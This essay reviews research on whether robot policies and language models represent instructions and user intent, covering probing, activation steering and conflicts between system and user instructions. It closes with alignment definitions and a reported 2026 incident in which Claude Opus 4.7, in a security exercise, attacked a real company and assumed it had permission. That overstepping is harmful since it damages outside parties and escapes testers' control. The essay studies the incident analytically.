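| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

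A robot choosing at random among the six objects would go for the instructed one about 17 percent of the time, so every policy did worse than chance. Clumsiness cannot explain this, because the robots usually put the wrong object in the basket without trouble.

### Do the words have any effect?

The policies do respond to language. Jiang and colleagues replaced whole instructions with random sentences, such as one about a rusty trophy next to a banana, and measured success on the usual task. Success fell from at least 98 percent to between 49 and 87 percent in the Object group, and from at least 97 percent to between 4 and 12 percent in the Goal group. Each policy had trained on all of LIBERO, so the same networks that ignored a request for milk chose the correct task in scenes where they had needed the instruction during training.

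Even there, the policies may not have processed the object names. When Jiang and colleagues replaced only those names with random nouns, success in the Goal group was still between 49 and 82 percent. The rest of the instruction was apparently often sufficient to identify a familiar routine.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, traced the effect of words inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They ran each policy on a correct instruction and an altered one, copied one layer's activations from the first run into the second, and measured how this changed the error in the policy's movements relative to the human demonstration. In GR00T, naming something absent from the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym. Reversing a direction such as "left" hardly changed the overall pattern of activations but had a much larger effect on the error.

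Most of these results come from a fast approximation to the copying procedure. The approximation agreed closely with the exact procedure in GR00T (correlation of 0.95) but not in π0.5 (0.09), so the findings for GR00T are more reliable. Wulff and Cangelosi also point out that they compared every movement with the original demonstration, so their experiments show that words influence the movement, but not that the hand goes to the right place.

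### The word and the object in the image

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the instructed object from the two VLAs' activations. The probes were right on essentially every held-out example, both before and after the policies' training on these tasks, so the activations still encode which object was named.

But the probes read the average of the activations at the instruction's words, and one of those words names the object. A probe given only the raw words could probably do as well, and Jiang and colleagues do not report that baseline. Their result shows that the network retains the word "milk", but not that it has connected the word to a particular carton in the image.

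Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, looked for this connection in a WAM called OpenWAM, which divides the image from its main camera into 80 patches, each with its own activations. Using 515 instructions in 256 scenes, they trained a linear probe to tell whether a patch belonged to the instructed object or to another possible target. A probe that ignores the instruction scores exactly 50 percent on this test, because the red cup's patches count as the target under one instruction and as a non-target under the other.

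The probe averaged 51.5 percent over 270 places in the network. Ji and colleagues also trained a counterpart of OpenWAM on counterfactual demonstrations, in which the same starting scene led to different movements under different instructions. On this counterpart, the probe averaged 77.5 percent. It reached 90 percent at 91 places in the counterpart and at none in the original. A shorter course of the same training also raised success in new scenes from 11 to 48 percent.

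The two probing results look contradictory, with near-perfect accuracy in one study and near-chance accuracy in the other. But the studies probed different networks, and different places within them. The simplest explanation that fits both results is that the object's name can still be decoded at the words of the instruction, but the representation of the image barely indicates which object was named.

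Robot policies seem more likely to pick up the correct object when they encode it. Across 36 instructions, a one-standard-deviation increase in probe accuracy was associated with about three times the odds of success, though the uncertainty is large (95 percent interval 1.03 to 8.6).

Attention is a less useful guide. Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each part of the input contributes, through attention, to the robot's movement. On LIBERO, the instruction accounted for 26 to 28 percent in π0.5 and 19 to 23 percent in GR00T, and its share was lower on real robots. In one case, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but π0.5's attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot took the tomato sauce.

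One word can settle which cup to take, so a small share of attention does not mean that the instruction has little influence. In OpenWAM, Ji and colleagues found no correlation between success and attention to the words that distinguish one instruction from another. The counterpart that followed instructions attended to those words about a fifth less than the original did. But selectivity increased after training in all their comparisons, meaning that the instructed object's patches attended to those words more strongly than the other object's patches did.

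### Separating the instruction from the habit

Ji and colleagues propose that two signals compete in the image patches. A prior signal P marks the object that the policy usually takes, whatever the instruction. An instruction signal I marks the object that the instruction names. Suppose the usual target is the blue cup, and let r and b be the activations due to the appearance of the red and blue cups:

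| Instruction | Red cup's patches | Blue cup's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the red cup | r + I | b + P |
| Pick up the blue cup | r | b + P + I |

Subtracting the blue cup's activations from the red cup's in each row gives two differences:

D_red = (r − b − P) + I

D_blue = (r − b − P) − I

Everything in brackets is the same under both instructions. Half the difference between the two lines therefore isolates the instruction signal, and half their sum gives the rest:

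I = (D_red − D_blue) / 2

U = (D_red + D_blue) / 2 = r − b − P

For example, suppose that along some direction r = 3, b = 1, P = 8 and I = 2, and that the hand goes to the cup with the larger total. The totals are 5 for red and 9 for blue when the network is told to take the red cup, and 3 and 11 when it is told to take the blue cup, so the hand takes the blue cup both times. The differences, red minus blue, are −4 and −8, which give the correct value of 2 for I and −6 for U. But U would also be −6 if the cups looked identical and P were 6. Because the method cannot separate the habit from the cups' appearance, Ji and colleagues call U the "prior-associated component".

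The calculation also assumes that an instruction has the same effect for either cup. If the effects differ, I is their average and U includes half the difference.

### Editing the two signals

If a strong prior signal outweighs a weak instruction signal, strengthening the instruction signal or moving the prior signal to the other object should redirect the hand. Ji and colleagues tried both on the original OpenWAM, in 132 scenes with two possible targets. They edited the signals at one layer, about a third of the way through the network, without changing the weights.

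- **Enhance I:** they calculated I for each scene, multiplied it by 32 and added it to the instructed object's patches.
- **Move P:** they averaged U over scenes, subtracted a multiple of it from the instructed object's patches and added the same amount to the other object's.

Without an edit, the robot completed 5 of the 132 new instructions (3.8 percent). Enhancing I raised this to 70 (53.0 percent), and moving P raised it to 67 (50.8 percent). With the original instructions, the robot still completed at least 131 of the 132 tasks. Merely damaging the network could hardly produce these gains, because the robot had to grasp a particular object and finish the task with it.

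However, the edits were large. In a typical scene, the vector added to enhance I was two to three times as long as the whole prior-associated component. The edits also relied on the simulator's record of which patches belonged to which object, so they in effect marked the correct object for the policy. Any large change to an object's patches might make the robot reach for it. Adding a random vector of the same length to the same patches would test this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

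The edit to I is more informative because its direction comes from the network's response to the instruction. The edit to P uses the same direction under both instructions. It shows that the network's habit depends on something in those patches and that researchers can transfer the habit to another object.

### Training the network to mark the instructed object

The next experiment avoids pointing to the object when the robot acts. Linear-decodability supervision (LDS) attaches linear probes to three of OpenWAM's 30 layers and trains the network so that the probes can find the instructed object:

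training loss = error in predicted video and actions + 0.25 × error of the probes

For the new instructions, the network receives labels showing where the target is in the first image, but no demonstrations of how to reach it. The researchers remove the probes after training, so the probes themselves cannot guide the robot.

The algebra above explains why this should strengthen I. Let w be a probe's weights, and let w·I be the weighted sum that the probe computes from I. To pick the red cup under one instruction and the blue cup under the other, the probe needs

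w·(U + I) > 0 and w·(U − I) < 0

Together these require w·I to be larger than the size of w·U. The network can satisfy this by making I larger, making U smaller in the direction the probe reads, or both.

Ji and colleagues measured the signals before and after this training, in scenes the network had received no labels for. The first two rows give the norm, or length, of each signal after averaging over scenes. The other two give the signals along the direction that the researchers estimated later layers use to choose the movement.

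| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of I | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Norm of U | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| I along the estimated direction | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| U along the estimated direction | −9.5 | −5.5 |

I is still shorter than U after training, so the norms alone would not predict a change in behaviour, but the totals in the last two rows do. When the instruction names the less usual object, U + I rose from −6.7 before training, which favours the usual object, to +7.3 afterwards, which favours the instructed one. When the instruction names the usual object, U − I is negative both before and after training, which correctly favours that object.

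Ji and colleagues conclude that training mainly amplified a signal the network already had, because the signal kept nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.90). This is fair but incomplete, because by the same figures the part of the new signal at right angles to the old one has a length of about 6, longer than the whole original signal.

On LIBERO-CF, the training raised OpenWAM's success rate from 5.1 to 65.1 percent and the share of trials in which the gripper touched the instructed object from 14.4 to 90.3 percent. Two other WAMs also improved. The table shows how often each policy followed the new instruction and how often it completed the usual task instead. The last two columns give results in scenes without labels, from separate training runs that withheld all labels for 7 of the 24 scenes.

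| Policy | New instruction followed | Usual task done instead | Followed, scenes without labels | Usual task instead, scenes without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1% → 65.1% | 80.9% → 11.4% | 49.6% | 32.0% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% → 74.6% | 60.5% → 12.3% | 67.7% | 9.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% → 29.8% | 48.1% → 28.9% | 27.4% | 24.1% |

The scenes without labels give a better idea of what the networks learned, because the main training runs included labels for 46 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. In these scenes, OpenWAM followed the instruction about half the time, compared with 67 percent for new arrangements of objects in tasks that the labels covered. It also reverted to the usual task in almost a third of trials. This fits the internal measurements, in which the average instruction signal grew 6.4-fold in scenes with labels but only 4.2-fold in those without. The test is still limited,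 because the kinds of instruction change were familiar from other scenes. There were also so few tasks that the true rate at which OpenWAM follows the instruction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent.

Ji and colleagues also tested LDS on real robots. They trained three WAMs on demonstrations in which the robot only pressed a red button, then told them to press the green or blue one. Two policies never succeeded, and the third succeeded in 4 of 10 trials. With LDS, all three succeeded in every trial.

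Similar training barely changed the behaviour of most of the chess networks, possibly because the probe read only the last layer. In the robot policies, two of the three probes are placed early enough that many later layers can use the information they make decodable. LDS also gives the network new information about what the instructions refer to, so the gain doesn't come only from making existing information easier to decode.

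Marking the target more clearly does not always improve performance. When the new instruction changed where to put an object, LDS made LingBot-VA slightly better at bringing it to the right place, but success fell from 14.4 to 13.2 percent as the share of trials with a proper grasp dropped from 95 to 64 percent. Ji and colleagues suspect that LingBot-VA shares too many of its weights between images and movements, so training one disturbs the other.

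### Irrelevant or outweighed?

When a policy encodes one object and takes another, the encoded target might have no effect on the movement, like the inert grids in language models, or it might have an effect that is too weak to overcome habit. Ji and colleagues argue for the second explanation and present the first as the prevailing view, citing Jiang and colleagues. But Jiang and colleagues explicitly decline to say what causes the failure, and their title, *Encoded but Not in Control*, fits either explanation.

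For OpenWAM, the evidence favours the second reading. The best evidence comes from a transplant that needs no record of where the objects are. Ji and colleagues took the activations for the first image from the network trained with LDS, at the layer they had edited before, and inserted them into the original network, whose later layers then processed them. They measured how far the first 32 movement commands brought the hand towards the instructed object rather than the other one. The transplant recovered 98 percent of the improvement due to LDS in scenes with labels and 88 percent in scenes without. The original later layers could therefore already use a clear mark on the target, but they had not been receiving a clear enough one.

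This does not prove that the faint original signal had any effect at its normal strength. Such an effect is hard to test because the robot followed so few of the new instructions that erasing the signal could hardly have made it follow fewer. The evidence also comes from a single trained network. Nobody has reported the same edits for π0.5 or GR00T, where the near-perfect probes read the words of the instruction rather than the image. In those policies, the target's name might never reach the image patches, leaving nothing to amplify.

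Both low and high probe scores need careful interpretation. In the original OpenWAM, a linear probe of the image patches barely beat chance, yet amplifying an instruction signal in a similar network redirected the robot's hand. Objects look so different from scene to scene that a single probe for all scenes can easily miss a small, consistent signal. The probes with near-perfect scores read information that did not determine which object the robot took.

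### Why predicting video was not enough

These results concern how a policy represents the current situation, specifically which object in the scene is the target. A policy that can also predict how the scene will change might do better. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for a predictive model in OpenVLA, a VLA that has no component for prediction. They trained probes on its activations to predict how its encoding of the camera image would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. The best probes explained 9 to 18 percent of the variance one step ahead and 52 to 67 percent at 30 steps, more than probes given only the encoding of the current image. This advantage was smaller in versions fine-tuned on LIBERO.

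A simpler explanation could account for this result, which Molinari and colleagues take as evidence of an internal world model. In their recordings, each situation has only one continuation, in which the robot carries on with its task. A probe could therefore predict the next images even if the network encoded only what the robot is about to do or how far it has got. A predictive world model must also encode what would happen if the robot did something else. Molinari and colleagues also did not edit the activations, so their study does not show whether the policy uses the information the probe finds.

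WAMs train on prediction, yet FastWAM and LingBot-VA still went for the usual object in more than 96 percent of Jiang and colleagues' trials. The formula from *LangForce* explains why if we replace actions with future images. If every demonstration in a kitchen shows the blue cup going into the drawer, a model can always predict this future correctly without using the instruction. Better prediction of the same recordings would not help. A predictive world model can represent what happens if the hand goes to the red cup or to the blue one, but something else has to select between these futures according to the instruction.

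The predicted video does influence the movement in Motus, another WAM, which starts from random noise and refines it in 20 steps into eight future images and 16 movements. Ji and colleagues ran Motus on pairs of instructions that differed by one word and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying only the activations from the part of the network that handles video shifted the movements almost completely to those of the other instruction, so instructions can reach the movements through the video representation. Nearly all of the instruction's effect entered in the first of the 20 steps. But the researchers could test this on only 6 of the 87 pairs, because in the rest, changing the word had no detectable effect on the robot's behaviour.

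In counterfactual demonstrations, the same first image leads to the red cup under one instruction and to the blue cup under another. A model must therefore learn to use the instruction to predict either video reliably. Collecting such demonstrations requires returning to the same starting scene, which is often impossible with public robot recordings. LDS needs only the recorded first image, a new instruction and an outline of the object named in that instruction.

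## Do language models represent the instruction itself and what the user wants?

The robot probes tested for one part of an instruction, the name of an object. Chatbots also receive requests for a particular length, format or tone. A probe could test for the content of such a request, whether the model will comply, or the user's goal. Researchers have studied compliance most and users' goals least.

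There is good evidence that models encode what they are asked to do. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models pairs of prompts with the same adjective but different instructions, such as to state its antonym or its comparative form. They took the activations at the instruction's last punctuation mark, before the model had read the adjective, and copied them into a run that contained only the adjective and a filler symbol. This raised the correct answer in the model's ranking of possible next words, so the copied activations already encoded the task in a usable form.

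Bigoulaeva and colleagues also reworded each contrasting instruction 200 times and found that the activations clustered by task. The clusters may partly reflect vocabulary, since most ways of asking for an antonym mention opposites.

### Can a probe tell whether a model will comply?

In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer would comply before the model began writing it. Each prompt combined a task, such as writing a letter, with an instruction that a program can check, such as including a certain word. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The probes scored 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on new types of instruction.

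The probes therefore did not detect a general sign of compliance, and may not even have detected compliance with particular instructions. If a model includes required words more reliably than it keeps to a word limit, a probe can score well just by detecting which type of instruction the model was given. Such a probe would work on new tasks but fail on new types of instruction, which is the pattern Heo and colleagues found.

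Their intervention suggests that the direction somewhat influences compliance. Moving the activations along it raised the share of compliant answers by 2 to 6 percentage points, more than random changes did, without making the answers worse. To find out what the direction encodes, they varied the familiarity of the task, the difficulty of the instruction and the phrasing of the prompt, and found that phrasing mattered most. But this test used only 20 prompts, one type of instruction and two models, and the researchers leave open what the direction encodes.

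Sensitivity to phrasing doesn't rule out understanding, because some phrasings are clearer than others. A stronger test would use many rewordings of a request that people find equally clear. If the direction predicted which ones a model would follow, it would be tracking something about how the model responds to the wording rather than how hard the request is.

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) supports the view that models have no single internal sign of compliance. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained probes to tell compliant from non-compliant answers on nine tasks, from counting characters to writing in a formal style. A probe trained on all nine was 4 to 8 points less accurate, depending on the model, than the average of the probes trained on a single task. The single-task probes transferred to some related tasks but not to most others. Similarly, *Unveiling Instruction-Specific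 Neurons & Experts* (2025) found that the neurons active for different instructions overlap most when the instructions are of the same type.

Rocchetti and Ferrara also report that their probes were near chance before the answer began and 85 to 95 percent accurate during it. They conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write instead of planning it. The experiment cannot show this, because the researchers fed the probed model a fixed set of answers, many of them written by other models or taken from existing texts. The activations before an answer depend only on the prompt, so the probe could not use them to predict which ready-made answer would follow. Once the answer began, the probe only had to detect whether the text met the requirement, which is different from detecting whether the model was checking its own work.

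Heo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* that a model's internal states improve estimates of whether it has followed an instruction, but remain inadequate in more complex cases, even when the model writes its own answers.

### Does the instruction change how the model reads?

*Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models, like people, read a text differently depending on what they are told to look for. In five yes-or-no tasks, the model had to judge whether a text was grammatical, contained a stereotype, contained coherent reasoning, fitted common knowledge of the world, or gave the right conclusion to a short story about people moving objects.

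They trained linear probes at every layer to predict the correct answer from the activations at either the words of the text or the model's answer. They put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four solved examples. These changes moved the accuracy of the text probes by at most 0.7 points, compared with 2.2 points for the answer probes. The text probes did about equally well when the text came first, even though the model had not yet read the instruction and the text's activations could not reflect it.

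The accuracy of the text probes was also a poor guide to how well a model did on the task. Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. It was −0.15 between task accuracy and text probe accuracy. For the answer probes it was 0.62, which is unsurprising because they read the place where the model writes "yes" or "no".

Waldis and colleagues then tested the instruction's effect by blocking attention to it. When they stopped only the text from attending to the instruction, correct answers fell by 4 points and the text probes' accuracy fell by 0.8 points. When they stopped everything after the instruction from attending to it, correct answers fell by 58 points, while the text probes' accuracy again fell by 0.8 points and the answer probes' accuracy fell by 3.

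The 58-point drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Accuracy fell from about 66 percent with the instruction first to about 8 percent. Guessing "yes" or "no" would give about 50 percent, so in most cases the models must have stopped answering in the required form. The researchers acknowledge that this contributed to the drop. The smaller intervention is better evidence because the answers kept their form and the models lost little accuracy by reading the text without the instruction.

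The information grew mainly at the answer in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, it grew by 46 percent at the answer and 30 percent at the text. Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mostly select from information the model has already encoded.

This is plausible for their tasks, but the probes tested whether a text was grammatical, not whether the instruction had asked about grammar. A model trained on ordinary writing would probably encode grammatical errors whatever its instructions. If researchers train a new probe for each prompt, accuracy can also stay the same while the direction that carries the information changes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found such changes in the directions that separate true from false statements. Probes trained on one set of arithmetic statements transferred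 only weakly to statements of fact without an instruction, but transferred with an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to assess the truth. So an instruction can change how a model encodes a text even if it adds little information.

The robot policy OpenWAM followed instructions better once its activations for the image marked the instructed object. Language models seem to do many tasks without similar marking in their activations for the text, probably because they can attend to the instruction while generating their response.

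### When two instructions conflict

A chatbot often receives instructions from both a developer, who writes a system instruction that applies to every conversation, and a user, who writes messages. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between the two, such as a developer asking for JSON (a structured data format) and a user asking for plain prose. When only one instruction was present, every model obeyed it at least 94 percent of the time. In conflicts, the models followed the system instruction between 10 percent (Llama-3.1-8B) and 96 percent of the time.

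The researchers probed Llama at the last position before its answer to predict which side would win. The best of three linear methods reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5. A baseline classifier without access to activations reached 0.80, so the probe's advantage was 17 points. The baseline used only surface features of the prompt: which conflict it was, the style in which each side phrased its instruction, and which of the two instructions came from the developer. In two other models, the probe's advantage was 20 and 16 points.

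Even the 17-point advantage may overstate what the probe found. If a model always prefers prose to JSON and bullet points to numbered lists, whoever asks for them, then whose instruction it follows depends on the combination of which formats conflict and who asked for which. The baseline adds a separate score for each of these two factors, and no such sum can express every combination. A probe could therefore beat it by detecting the model's preferred format, without finding any signal about whose instruction takes priority. A baseline with a separate score for each combination would show how much of the advantage remains.

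Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested whether their directions could change the outcome in four of the conflicts. They added each direction to Llama's activations at layer 12 and counted only coherent answers. Without this filter, one setting would have appeared to double compliance with the system instruction, even though 98 percent of its answers were repetitive loops.

| Direction added | Coherent answers that followed the system instruction |
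|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Probe for a single conflict, strength 5 | 11% to 26% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 40% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 53% |
| Direction that best separated the outcomes | 16% |

The direction that was best for decoding was almost useless for steering. The three probing methods found nearly unrelated directions, although each direction separated the outcomes. The averaged direction clearly affects what Llama does, and general disruption is an unlikely explanation because the single probes had weak effects at the same strength. But the effect of the averaged direction was uneven, with six of the eight combinations of conflict and arrangement exceeding 65 percent and two hardly changing.

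Such an effect can easily mislead. In an earlier attempt, *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) found that steering strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, and that random directions also increased compliance.

All 41 conflicts concern form, style or simple content requirements that a program can check. They show which instruction a model will obey, but not whether it encodes why the developer wanted JSON. The reason matters because prose defeats the developer's purpose if another program has to read the answer, but may do no harm if JSON is only a habit.

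### Purpose, wording and chance

In *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) try to measure a model's sensitivity to intent from its answers alone. They argue that a model with a good world model should give similar answers to different wordings of the same request and different answers when the purpose changes. They define purpose by the answers a request calls for, so a question about a coin toss and a question about whether a random number is positive can count as having the same purpose if both call for a 1 or a 0 with equal probability.

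Their method splits the variance of a model's numerical answers, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = variance due to purpose + variance due to wording + variance due to chance

The part of the variation in answers due to purpose is the variance of the average answer across purposes. The part due to wording is how much the average answer differs between prompts with the same purpose. The rest is variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

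Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many sandwiches to make for either 4 or 10 guests. They word each question in two ways and ask each version twice.

| Guests | Wording | Answers | Average for the wording | Average for the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "How many sandwiches do I need?" | 3, 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | "What would be enough sandwiches?" | 7, 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | "How many sandwiches do I need?" | 11, 13 | 12 | 14 |
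| 10 | "What would be enough sandwiches?" | 15, 17 | 16 | 14 |

The averages for the two purposes are each 4 away from the overall average of 10, so purpose contributes a variance of 4² = 16. The average for each wording is 2 away from the average for its purpose, so wording contributes 2² = 4. Each answer is 1 away from the average for its wording, so chance contributes 1² = 1. The total is 21, of which purpose accounts for 76 percent, wording for 19 percent and chance for 5 percent.

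Kunievsky and Evans applied this to 15 everyday questions, for example about taxes, journey times and how long a supply of medicine would last. To vary the wording, they translated each question through two other languages and back into English, and kept the 50 most diverse versions. They combined each version with three values, such as three incomes, and collected 50 answers for each combination, or 7,500 per question. The figures below are averages of their published shares over all 15 questions, except for the last column, which covers one question about how many trucks someone needs to move 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes.

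| Model | Purpose | Wording | Chance | Purpose, truck question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 8% | 5% | 86% | 4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 12% | 5% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 33% | 6% | 61% | 81% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 22% | 8% | 70% | 52% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 25% | 8% | 67% | 42% |

Purpose accounts for more of the variance in the larger models, mainly because their repeated answers vary less. They are no less sensitive to wording than the smaller models. The pattern doesn't hold for every question. When the researchers asked what monthly rent would be equivalent to buying a house, purpose accounted for 20 percent of the variance in the largest Llama and 49 percent in the smaller Gemma. The Llama models come from three different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

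Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that a model can have a high share for purpose and still give wrong answers. A model that always recommended one truck per box would score 100 percent. A model can also be sensitive to purpose and have a low share. If three cities are about equally far from Sydney, for example, a good estimate of the travel time should hardly change with the city.

The main limitation is that every change of purpose also changes the literal request. "150 boxes" and "1,000 boxes" mean different things, and a model can tell them apart from the words alone. The method measures whether a model responds to the content of a request more than to its phrasing, which matters for instruction-following, but it doesn't test whether the model can recognize what someone wants when the words leave it out.

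### What models infer about their users

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked inside three language models for beliefs about 13 attributes of the user, including education, income, mood and intent. They showed a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user. They then trained two linear maps. One compresses the activations at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, and the other adds those numbers to the activations of a copy of the model that sees only a question about the user. The maps were trained to make the copy give the same answers as the model that read the conversation.

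The 128 numbers kept nearly all the information about the user that linear probes could recover from the full activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing them changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random edits of the same size. But the edits were not very precise, since they also changed 37 percent of its answers about other attributes.

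Studies of intent could overestimate how well their probes work if they test them only on artificial prompts. In a comparison with an earlier method, probes trained on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at an attribute had an average F1 score of 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both.

"User intent" in this study has only two values, benign and adversarial. Changing it made Llama refuse less often even when the request stayed the same, whereas changing the user's gender did not. This is good evidence that the model's response depends on its representation of the user as well as on the words of the request. However, the direction from adversarial to benign was almost the same as the directions from sceptical to trusting, from intolerant to tolerant of errors, and from hostile to conversational, with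 an average cosine similarity of 0.91. The edit may therefore have changed a general representation of the user as friendly.

Holmov and colleagues also define a model's belief by its answers to their questions, and have no record of what users wanted. So a probe can match those answers perfectly even when the model is wrong about the user.

Other studies have decoded more specific goals and beliefs, though these belonged to agents or characters the model was shown, not to a user giving it instructions. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a small network learned to predict the behaviour of agents in a grid world from recordings that did not state the agents' subgoals. Linear probes could still identify the subgoals about 30 percent of the time in the early layers and about 50 percent from the middle of the network.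 *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that probes could decode whether a character's belief was true or false from parts of a video model. The same kind of information about a user would help with the red cup, whose owner wrongly believes it is empty.

### The same words for different purposes

None of these studies shows that a model encodes a user's intent as distinct from the literal request. Holmov and colleagues come closest. They keep the request fixed while changing the model's belief about the user, but that belief is about what sort of person is asking, not what the person hopes to achieve.

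A direct test needs requests whose wording and purpose vary independently. Suppose someone asks a kitchen assistant about the red cup, either because they want a drink or because they are about to put the cup in a drawer:

| Request | Wants a drink | Wants to put the cup away |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there any coffee left in the red cup?" | Yes, but it's cold | Yes, so empty it first |
| "Did I finish the coffee in the red cup?" | No, but it's cold | No, so empty it first |

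The literal answer depends only on the wording of the request (the row), and the rest of a helpful reply depends only on the user's purpose (the column). Researchers could train a probe to identify the purpose from one wording and test it on the other. A probe that had learned only the words of the request would do no better than chance on the second wording.

Something in the conversation has to reveal the purpose, such as an earlier remark about being thirsty, and the probe might detect only that remark. The test therefore needs many different clues to each purpose, including indirect ones from natural conversations, and some should be kept out of the probe's training. It also needs a baseline classifier that is given the clues but no activations. The final request should be the same, word for word, for both purposes, as Ji and colleagues checked pixel by pixel that their robot received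 the same image under each instruction.

An intervention could then test whether the model uses the information the probe finds. If it does, changing the encoded purpose from drinking to putting away should replace "it's cold" with "empty it first" and leave the "yes" or "no" unchanged. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect. If the literal answer also changed, the edit would have altered more than the purpose.

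## When an agent misjudges its situation, has it failed to follow intent?

Suppose a kitchen assistant knows that its owner wants to put the red cup away, but mistakes the coffee in the cup for a dark glaze. It tells the owner to go ahead, and coffee spills into the drawer. The advice was bad, but it isn't obvious that the assistant failed to follow the owner's intent.

Under Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, a misjudgment alone is not a failure to follow intent. His 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* defines alignment by an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. In his example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. Knowing this preference would make the assistant more useful, but it is already aligned because it is trying to get what that person wants and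 apples are its best guess.

Misjudgment and indifference are worth separating because they need different remedies. A better camera would help a well-meaning assistant that misjudges the cup, but it wouldn't stop an assistant that is indifferent to the drawer from ruining it.

### The pointers problem

One can object that a wish is about things in the world, so if nothing in a system corresponds to the drawer or the coffee, the system can keep the drawer dry only by accident.

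John Wentworth makes a related argument about how to give an AI system the right goal in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people's wishes refer to variables in their own mental models of the world, and that people never observe many of these variables directly. For example, someone who wants distant strangers to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just to hear that they are. A system that pursues this wish has to find what in the world, or in its own model, corresponds to "distant strangers" and "happy". Sometimes nothing does, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy.

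This limits Christiano's position but does not refute it. An assistant that can usually recognize coffee may miss it once and still have been trying to keep the drawer dry, but one that can never tell a full cup from an empty one cannot try to keep coffee in particular out of the drawer. Christiano accepts a similar limit, noting that if an assistant can't even recognize the person it works for, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned with that person.

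Trying to do something also includes finding out what it requires. A person who cares about the drawer checks that the cup is empty before putting it in. If an assistant never looks, or sees the coffee and finds a reason to disregard it, its ignorance is evidence about what it is trying to do.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits it has been given (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). This definition leaves out motive, so an honest mistake can be an alignment failure if the model makes it often enough.

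### Four cases

A system can represent its situation rightly or wrongly, and it can carry out a request or not:

| | Request carried out | Request not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation represented rightly** | The robot identifies the red cup and puts it in the left drawer. | The robot identifies the red cup but takes the blue one out of habit. |
| **Situation represented wrongly** | The robot mistakes the red cup for the blue one but takes it anyway, because it always takes the cup nearest the sink. | In dim light, the robot mistakes the orange cup for the red one and puts it away. |

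The robot policies that encoded the named object but took a different one belong in the top right of the table. The table covers only the literal request, not the owner's wider intent.

Correcting an agent's misjudgment can show which of the two failures has occurred. If someone turns on the light and the robot then takes the red cup, the misjudgment explains the failure. If it takes the wrong cup again, the misjudgment was at most part of the cause. Researchers have applied such tests to several serious incidents from 2026.

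### A real company with the wrong name

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional organization and find a hidden piece of information. Testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack, so the models did not violate the request as worded, but they clearly went against what the testers wanted.

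Claude Opus 4.7's task was to break into a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked it instead. This is a simple case of the pointers problem, since the model matched a name in its instructions to the wrong company.

The model knew that the company was real. When researchers interrupted the record of the attack to ask, it said so 89 percent of the time. But 75 percent of the time it also said that it had permission, and it thought the likeliest explanation was an arrangement between the company and the organizers. The researchers then replayed parts of the attack with extra information:

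| Information added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all reading only |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Only information about permission made a difference, as we would expect if the model was mistaken about permission. Of the incidents, this one best fits Christiano's picture of an assistant that is wrong about the facts.

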